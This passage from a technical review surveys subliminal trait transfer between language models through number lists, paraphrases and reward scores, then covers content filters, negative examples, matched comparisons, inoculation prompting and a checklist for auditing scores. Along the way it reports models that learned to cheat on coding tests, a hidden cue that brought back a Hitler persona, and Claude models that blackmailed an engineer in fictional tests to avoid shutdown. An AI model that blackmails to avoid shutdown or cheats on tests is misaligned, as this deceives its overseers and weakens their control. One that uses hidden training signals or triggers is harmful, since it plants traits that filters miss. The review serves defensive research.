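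*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) contradicts this conclusion. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for every rank, but low ranks need larger rates. When Feng and colleagues used the same model and tuned the learning rate at each rank, the peak at middle ranks disappeared. Transfer was strongest at rank 1 and declined steadily as the rank increased.

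Feng and colleagues also varied the amount of data. With 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, the rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time and the fully fine-tuned one 3%. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning transferred the preference strongly. Repeating 10,000 lists 40 times did not have the same effect. They suggest that limits on a student's flexibility favor simple changes, such as a general liking for cats, over memorizing the lists. Penalties on large weight changes also strengthened transfer in high-rank students, which supports this explanation.

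The two groups agree that full fine-tuning has little effect with small datasets, but they disagree on whether LoRA is necessary. Feng and colleagues have the stronger evidence, since a single clear case of transfer without LoRA is enough to show that it isn't. However, they reported each student's result at the learning rate that gave the most transfer, so their figures show how much transfer is possible rather than how much a typical developer would get.

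Blank and colleagues reported that transfer requires an adaptive optimizer, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight, but Nief and colleagues got similar transfer without one, using the same Qwen model and about the same amount of data. In Feng and colleagues' tests, training without an adaptive optimizer produced transfer with 100,000 different lists but not with 10,000 repeated ones. An adaptive optimizer is therefore not always necessary, but it is unclear why Nief and colleagues got transfer with so little data.

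Some studies appear to disagree because they measure the trait differently. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) found little decline at high ranks in a different Qwen model trained on 100,000 lists. It measured the probability of the trait answer, which rose about 48-fold at rank 8 and 31-fold at rank 256. An answer can become 31 times as likely and still be too rare to appear in a sample of responses.

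### Different models

Tang and colleagues found transfer with full fine-tuning in a model with 160 million parameters, which is further evidence that LoRA is not essential. They also used many versions of this model to test whether teacher and student need to share starting weights. The table compares students trained on a biased teacher's numbers with control students trained on unbiased numbers.

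| Teacher and student | Students that exceeded every control | Their median gain in the animal's probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Traits can pass between models that don't share weights, but transfer is far stronger when they do. Some of the strongest results between different models came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

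These results also bear on the coding experiment, where the effect on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 was thought to require readable cues in the reasoning because a purely subliminal effect would not reach other base models. That inference is weaker if hidden signals can sometimes cross between models, though readable cues remain the simpler explanation.

*Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports transferring positive sentiment about subjects including Catholicism, the United Kingdom and Stalin between model families through normal-looking text. Feng and colleagues note that follow-up work found subtle traces of the preferences in this kind of data, and that people and language models could often identify them by reading it. A better content filter might help in such cases.

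### Paraphrases, related traits and scores

Gisler and colleagues tried to rule out readable traces of the teacher's preference by holding the meaning of the text constant. A GPT-4.1 nano teacher, prompted to love a particular animal, paraphrased 1,000 sentences that had nothing to do with animals. A judge discarded unfaithful paraphrases, and a keyword filter removed any related to the animal. The researchers then trained students on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases and compared them with students trained on paraphrases from an unprompted teacher.

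The student's preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points and for eagles by 11.1. The gains for elephants and wolves were below 3 points, and the 3.6-point gain for owls was not statistically significant. When the teacher paraphrased sentences that insulted its favorite animal, the student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points and for eagles by 12.8. Humans did not systematically check the paraphrases, so slight differences in meaning may remain.

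This doesn't contradict Nief and colleagues, because the students were trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which does not disclose whether it uses LoRA. It also doesn't conflict with studies that use paraphrasing as a defense, because here the biased teacher wrote the paraphrases and could add its own signal. Those studies disagree with each other. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites evidence that paraphrasing destroys the signal, whereas *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that students still acquired the trait from paraphrased data in many configurations.

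In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026), students often moved toward a trait related to the teacher's. For example, training on the outputs of a teacher prompted to prefer emerald could raise a student's probability of answering "green" more than that of "emerald". Zhao and Zhong compared 30 possible answers in each of 900 cases, and in 75.3% of cases another answer gained more than the teacher's trait. The teacher's trait gained most in about a quarter of cases, compared with the 3% expected if all 30 answers were equally likely to do so. Every student used rank-8 LoRA, so these results don't show whether LoRA is necessary.

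A student can also pick up a trait without training on a teacher's text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), students wrote lists of invented words or numbers, and a judge with a preference for one animal scored them. GRPO then made the higher-scoring lists more likely. Kim and Choi compared each student with one whose judge preferred a different animal. They detected transfer of the judge's preference in 17 of 46 valid settings, and it disappeared when they removed only the part of the reward that differed between the two judges.

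These effects were small, typically changing the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7%. In several settings, the students' actual answers did not measurably change. Judges built on a different model family produced no detectable transfer. Even so, checking the students' lists for animal names would not have prevented the effect, because it came from the scores.

### What a content filter can certify

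A content filter removes examples that contain whatever it checks for, except those it misses. This is useful because explicit instructions, false statements and special-cased code can all teach a model unwanted behavior directly. But the filter checks each example separately, and the model also learns from how often different kinds of examples appear.

Suppose a neutral teacher starts 10% of its number lists with a 7, and an owl-loving teacher starts 12% of its lists with a 7. A single list starting with 7 is only 1.2 times as likely to come from the second teacher, so there is no reason to reject it. But in 10,000 lists from each teacher, the expected counts are 1,000 and 1,200, and chance would usually move the first count by only about 30. Comparing the whole datasets would easily reveal the difference.

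That comparison requires lists from a neutral version of the teacher and a guess about which statistic to measure. Simple counts sometimes capture much of the signal. Tang and colleagues replaced a biased teacher's numbers with independent random draws that matched only how often each number came first in the teacher's lists. This preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in their smaller models, but only 5% to 36% in a larger family. Earlier studies of larger chat models found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect, so the signal in those models seems to depend on the order of the numbers.

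Selection alone can also pass on a trait, even if the teacher writes none of the examples. Feng and colleagues studied a method that starts with existing pairs of approved and rejected answers. It scores each pair by how much a prompt such as "You really love owls" increases a model's preference for the approved answer, then keeps the highest-scoring pairs. In some datasets, training on these pairs made a student mention owls more often. Every pair could pass inspection individually, because the bias comes from which pairs are kept.

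Filtering the data also cannot guarantee that the trained model is free of undesirable traits, because the same data can affect students very differently. The 25,800 lists that made one student name cats 87% of the time had almost no effect on another. Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking which model generated the data and testing that model directly for undesirable traits. Developers can also test the student, but a narrow test may miss the trait. Nief and colleagues' rank-8 student named cats 39.0% of the time with the system prompt used in training, but only 2.6% with an empty one. Many of Feng and colleagues' students answered "Qwen" when asked for a favorite animal in one word, yet mentioned the teacher's animal in replies to everyday questions.

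## Adding negative examples, matched comparisons and stated reasons

Tests on a finished model can miss an unintended preference, so it helps to show during training which of the features shared by the approved answers matters. A single rejected answer that is long but wrong refutes the rule "an answer is acceptable if it is correct or long". Approved answers can't refute this rule, because every correct answer satisfies it.

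### Outlier exposure

People who build anomaly detectors seldom have examples of the anomalies their systems will meet, but they can easily collect unrelated images. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, used such images as negative examples. In their main tests, a classifier sorted normal images into k known classes, and an image counted as anomalous if the highest class probability was low. They fine-tuned the classifier to minimize

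average over normal images of −log f_y(x) + λ · average over outliers of −(1/k) · Σ log f_c(x′),

where f_c is the probability of class c, y is the correct class and λ sets the weight of the outliers. The second term is lowest when the classifier gives every class the same probability. With ten classes, that value is 2.30, but it rises to 4.15 if the classifier gives one class 0.91 and the others 0.01 each.

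The normal images were CIFAR-10 photographs, and the outliers came from a huge collection of web pictures. At a threshold that caught 95% of anomalies from other data sets, outlier exposure cut the false alarm rate on normal images from 34.9% to 9.5%. A variant for density models helped with the house numbers. One model had given a house number a higher anomaly score than a CIFAR-10 image only 16% of the time, and this rose to 76% after outlier exposure. But catching 95% of the house numbers still meant false alarms on 87% of the CIFAR-10 images.

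Results depend heavily on the choice of outliers. When Hendrycks and colleagues made outliers by adding noise to images, the classifier memorized the noise and detected new anomalies no better than before. Using 30 kinds of outlier instead of 10 raised one measure of performance from 78.5% to 85.1%, but using 50 added only 0.2 points. With text, detection was weaker unless they first made the outliers resemble the normal data. Otherwise the network could separate the two sets by some easy cue, as the ideal classifier in the worked example did with length.

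### Deep SAD

Ruff and colleagues extended Deep SVDD to use a few labeled anomalies. Their method, Deep SAD, which they presented in *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2019), minimizes

(1/(n + m)) · [Σ ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² + η · Σ (‖φ(x̃ⱼ) − c‖²)^ỹⱼ] + weight decay.

The first sum covers n unlabeled items, most of them normal. The second sum, weighted by η, covers m labeled items, with ỹ = +1 for a normal item and −1 for an anomaly. The exponent −1 inverts an anomaly's squared distance from the center, so the loss is large when the network places an anomaly near the center.

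The two-weight inspection network from the section on one-class boundaries ignored scratches because no approved part had one. Suppose inspectors add one rejected part with brightness 1 and scratch length 1. If w₁ = 1, this part's squared distance from c is w₂², and the inverse of w₂² grows without limit as w₂ approaches zero. Training therefore keeps w₂ away from zero, and scratched parts get high anomaly scores. But if the network has a third weight for dents, and none of its examples has a dent, weight decay still drives that weight to zero.

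On CIFAR-10, with one kind of object as normal, the average AUC was 0.61 without labeled anomalies. It rose to 0.73 when labeled anomalies made up 1% of the training set, about 50 images, and to 0.78 at 5%. An ordinary classifier trained on the same data scored 0.56 and 0.64 at those two levels. The labeled anomalies in each run came from just one of the nine other kinds of object, but the test included all nine, so some of what the network learned carried over to new kinds. On pictures of clothing, where Deep SVDD already scored 0.89, the labels added about 0.01.

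*Deep Variational Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (2019) argues that Deep SAD owes its strength mainly to an earlier stage, which trains the network to compress and reconstruct images. That stage can't explain the gain from labels, because the version without labels had it too. Engineers still use Deep SAD, and *Multimodal Learning for Arcing Detection in Pantograph-Catenary Systems* (2026) builds on it to detect electrical arcs between trains and their overhead power lines.

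### Plausible wrong answers

Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, measured the value of wrong answers separately from that of correct ones. They fine-tuned one copy of a language model on correct answers to multiple-choice questions and another on wrong answers. Each candidate answer then got the score

log p₊(answer | question) − log p₋(answer | question),

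where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities from the two copies. The table shows accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, which asks for the best continuation of a text.

| Model and test | No fine-tuning | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B, ARC-Challenge | 60.0% | 66.3% | 81.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ARC-Challenge | 52.2% | 54.9% | 73.2% |
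| Mistral 7B, HellaSwag | 83.2% | 84.7% | 96.3% |

On ARC-Challenge, doubling the number of wrong answers from 64 to 128 raised Mistral's accuracy by nearly 15 points, while doubling the number of correct answers added less than one point on average. Results were similar when the original model replaced the copy trained on correct answers, so most of the gain came from the wrong answers.

The most useful negative examples were near misses, which are plausible wrong answers. If the question is which substance is a compound and the correct answer is "table salt", then "salt water" is a near miss. Training on correct answers alone made them more probable but barely lowered the probability of near misses. Irrelevant text from another test, such as "is playing the piano", also helped as a negative example, but accuracy with such text reached only about 70%. Near misses may work best because they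 have much the same subject, length and phrasing as the correct answer. These features largely cancel out in the likelihood ratio, and correctness is one of the few differences left.

Hamdan and Yuret think that a few hundred wrong answers can't teach a model much science, so they must bring out what it already knows. The second copy may instead have learned how test writers write wrong options. The result with irrelevant text counts against this as the whole explanation, since such text contains no information about those habits, but it leaves open how much of the remaining 11 points came from learning them. The method also only chooses among given answers, so the size of the gain may not carry over to models that write their own. In the mathematics training described earlier, whole wrong solutions added nothing until the researchers cut them at the bad step.

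### The habits of whoever picks the negatives

Rejected examples also come from a selection process, so they can strengthen an unintended preference. Suppose that reviewers in the worked example replace the unlabeled pool with answers they have rejected. About 90% of these answers are in fact wrong, but the reviewers skim long answers and catch mostly short errors, so only 20% of the rejected answers are long. If the features are still independent within each set, going from wrong to correct now adds 4.39 to the score instead of 1.79, and a short correct answer outranks a long wrong one. But the preference for length also grows, because going from short to long now adds log(0.8/0.2) − log(0.2/0.8) = 2.77 instead of 2.23.

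### Matching on a known feature

A developer who suspects that length is a problem can choose a comparison set with the same mix of lengths, as Nait Saada and colleagues did for web documents. The developer can also edit an exemplar so that only one property changes. Changing "the capital of Australia is Canberra" to "the capital of Australia is Sydney" leaves the length, tone and word order unchanged. *Mind the instructions* (2023) describes training on counterexamples to a misleading correlation as an effective remedy.

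Matched pairs leave existing preferences in place. When training depends only on how two answers differ, as in DPO, a feature that is the same in both has no effect, so a model that starts out favoring long answers will keep favoring them. Correcting this requires pairs that differ only in length and are labeled as equally good.

*Influence Tuning* (2021) lists another approach, which is to train a representation that omits the unwanted feature. Cohen, Kahana and Hoshen (2022), in *Red PANDA*, do this for anomaly detection. They give the example of traffic videos in which all taxi drivers are women and all bus drivers are men. A detector trained on these videos is likely to flag a woman driving a bus lawfully.

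Their method needs normal images, each labeled for the feature to ignore. It starts with a network trained on ImageNet and splits the images into groups by that label. Training then pushes the embeddings of different images apart, but only within each group. Each group tends to spread over the whole embedding space, so an image's position no longer indicates its group. To keep the embedding from losing the images' other information, a second network reconstructs each image from its embedding and label. The detector scores a new image by its distance from the nearest normal one.

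Cohen and colleagues tested this on images, using a training set that lacked certain combinations, such as one car model seen from one angle. The table compares Red PANDA with the same kind of scoring on unmodified ImageNet features. The last two columns give the probability that a harmless new combination gets a higher anomaly score than a familiar one, so 0.5 is ideal.

| Images | Feature to ignore | AUC, ImageNet features | AUC, Red PANDA | New combination scored higher, ImageNet features | Same, Red PANDA |
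| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cars | Viewing angle | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Toys | Camera direction | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Shoes | Photograph or sketch | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

On the shoes, Red PANDA detected real anomalies much better but handled harmless combinations slightly less well. Cohen and colleagues note that methods of this kind work less well on uncurated images, and they expect poor results when the groups have little in common. The labels may take almost no effort to produce, since CLIP could distinguish the photographs from the sketches with 99.97% accuracy, but someone still has to decide which feature to label.

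### When the matched feature is also evidence

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes correlations that come from sampling from those that exist in the world. If only the waterbird pictures in a data set have a photographer's signature, the correlation comes from how the pictures were collected, and removing the signature loses no useful evidence. But waterbirds do appear near water more often than other birds, so removing the background also removes evidence that helps identify them.

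The same can be true of length. Suppose that long answers to some questions are correct 80% of the time because they show their working, and short ones only 40% of the time. Half the answers in the pool are long, and the exemplars are a representative sample of the correct ones, so two-thirds of the exemplars are long. The scoring model's only inputs are length and the result of a rough correctness check, which 70% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones pass, whatever their length. The last column uses a pool resampled so that two-thirds of its answers are long.

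| Answer | Chance of being correct | Likelihood ratio, original pool | Likelihood ratio, matched pool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long, passes the check | 0.90 | 1.51 | 1.13 |
| Long, fails | 0.63 | 1.05 | 0.79 |
| Short, passes | 0.61 | 1.01 | 1.52 |
| Short, fails | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.56 |

The score ranks answers by their chance of being correct when it uses the original pool, but the matched pool compares each answer only with others of the same length, so a short answer that passes outranks a long one that passes. When choosing between a random long answer and a random short one, the system is right 80% of the time with the original pool and 71% with the matched one.

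Matching may still be the better choice if the score will be used to train a policy. The policy could learn to add words without adding any working, and length would then stop being evidence of correctness. There is less reason to give up those 9 points if the score will only rank existing answers.

### Inoculation prompting

With language models, an easier way to mark a feature as incidental is to ask for it during training. In *inoculation prompting*, developers add to each training example an instruction that requests the unwanted trait, then leave the instruction out when they use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training data included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often in capitals. When the instruction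 was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish, almost never in capitals.

This probably works because fine-tuning changes a token's score less when the model already gives that token a high probability. For example, if a prompt asking the model to begin with "Sure" raises the word's probability from 0.02 to 0.95, the size of the gradient on its score falls from 0.98 to 0.05. Two tests by Tan and colleagues support this explanation. A similar prompt that didn't mention the trait had no protective effect. A prompt that made sense only with knowledge of an invented fact worked after the model had learned the fact but not before.

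Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) invented the method independently. In *Inoculation Prompting*, they trained a Llama model to rate restaurant reviews using data in which every review that mentioned ambiance was favorable and no others were, then tested it on reviews with the opposite pattern. Telling the model during training that reviews about ambiance have higher ratings recovered most of the lost accuracy, while naming an irrelevant feature, such as shoe size, worked much worse.

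In four of the five experiments, prompts that drew out more of the trait before training also did more to keep the model from learning it, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. The fifth fits this pattern less well, because none of the prompts made an untuned Qwen model cheat on coding tests, yet they reduced the cheating it learned from its training data. Perhaps the prompts took effect only once training had taught the model to follow instructions.

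The method is also fragile. The prompt "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced a model's tendency to agree with users' mistakes much more than "Respond as if the above solution is correct" did. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that prompts requesting harmful behavior often failed to produce it, possibly because the models refused.

The trait often remains in the model and returns when the prompt includes cues from training. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), models trained with one inoculation prompt never identified themselves as Hitler when they had no system prompt. They did so 90% of the time when given the training prompt, which asked for a response that a well-known 20th-century person might have given, and close paraphrases also brought the trait back. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) uses an invented token as the cue. Its models' misalignment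 score rose from 0.21 to 0.51 when the test prompt mentioned the token, and often rose even when the prompt negated the instruction.

A more selective variant of inoculation can reduce this leakage. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reports that, on prompts that don't ask for the trait, the variant produces less of it than standard inoculation in all 36 comparisons, 33 of them statistically clear. But inoculation still protects only against traits that someone has noticed and described.

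### Explaining why an answer is good

Developers can also include the reasons in the demonstrations. In *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025), among models trained on data with misleading features, those that learned from reasons as well as labels did best on clean test data. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) found that adding written reasons to the labels improved results on unfamiliar tasks, especially for smaller models.

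*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison from the AI company Anthropic. The researchers wanted to stop Claude models from acting unethically in fictional scenarios, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They generated similar scenarios, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model did nothing unethical, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. Its average rate of misconduct on three tests fell only from 22% to 15%.

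For the next version, they gave the model extra instructions while it wrote the transcripts, such as being open about uncertainty and working within established rules. They removed these instructions before training. The model again did nothing unethical in the transcripts, but it explained its ethical reasoning more often. Training on the best of these sets cut the rate to about 3%. Comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts per set gave similar results.

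Training on 3 million tokens of conversations in which Claude advises people about their own ethical dilemmas worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of the scenarios, which had lowered the rate to about 1%. The rate was 19% when the researchers skipped the last step in preparing the advice, in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's statement of its values.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that reasons matter more than actions. Their experiments clearly show that approved actions alone were not enough, but they don't isolate the effect of the reasons. Training on the transcripts with the instructions removed may also have passed on other habits the instructions encouraged, as happened when GPT-4o-mini learned to cheat from honest solutions. The rewriting step may also have improved the advice. Deleting only the explanations from the same transcripts would test the effect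 of the reasons more directly.

### An order for auditing a score

All three kinds of information work best when developers know which features to worry about. The following checks are ordered from least to most effort, and each can reveal problems that the earlier ones miss.

1. Compare how often each feature occurs in the exemplars and in the comparison set. Length, layout, subject and author are good ones to start with. With 1,000 items in each set, a gap of more than about 5 percentage points is unlikely to be chance.
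2. Refit the score with a comparison set that has a different mix of the suspect feature, and see which rankings change. If a preference for length disappears when the lengths match, it came from the contrast between the two sets. If it persists, the embedding or another feature correlated with length may be responsible.
3. Edit one feature at a time in new outputs. Pad a short correct answer, then change one fact in a long one, and compare the effects on the score. For behavior nobody expected, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built an automated system that finds odd responses and tests explanations by editing the prompt. AI agents with tools for reading a model's internal activations predicted the results no better than agents that only read the transcript, so it is worth running the edits. If a model had inoculation prompts in training, test it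 with similar prompts as well.
4. Train a policy against the score, and track the suspect features alongside a separate measure of quality. A policy can find outputs unlike any in the earlier checks, such as the runaway answers in the PARED experiments. If a feature keeps growing while quality stalls, refit the discriminator or restrict the features it receives, then repeat the test.
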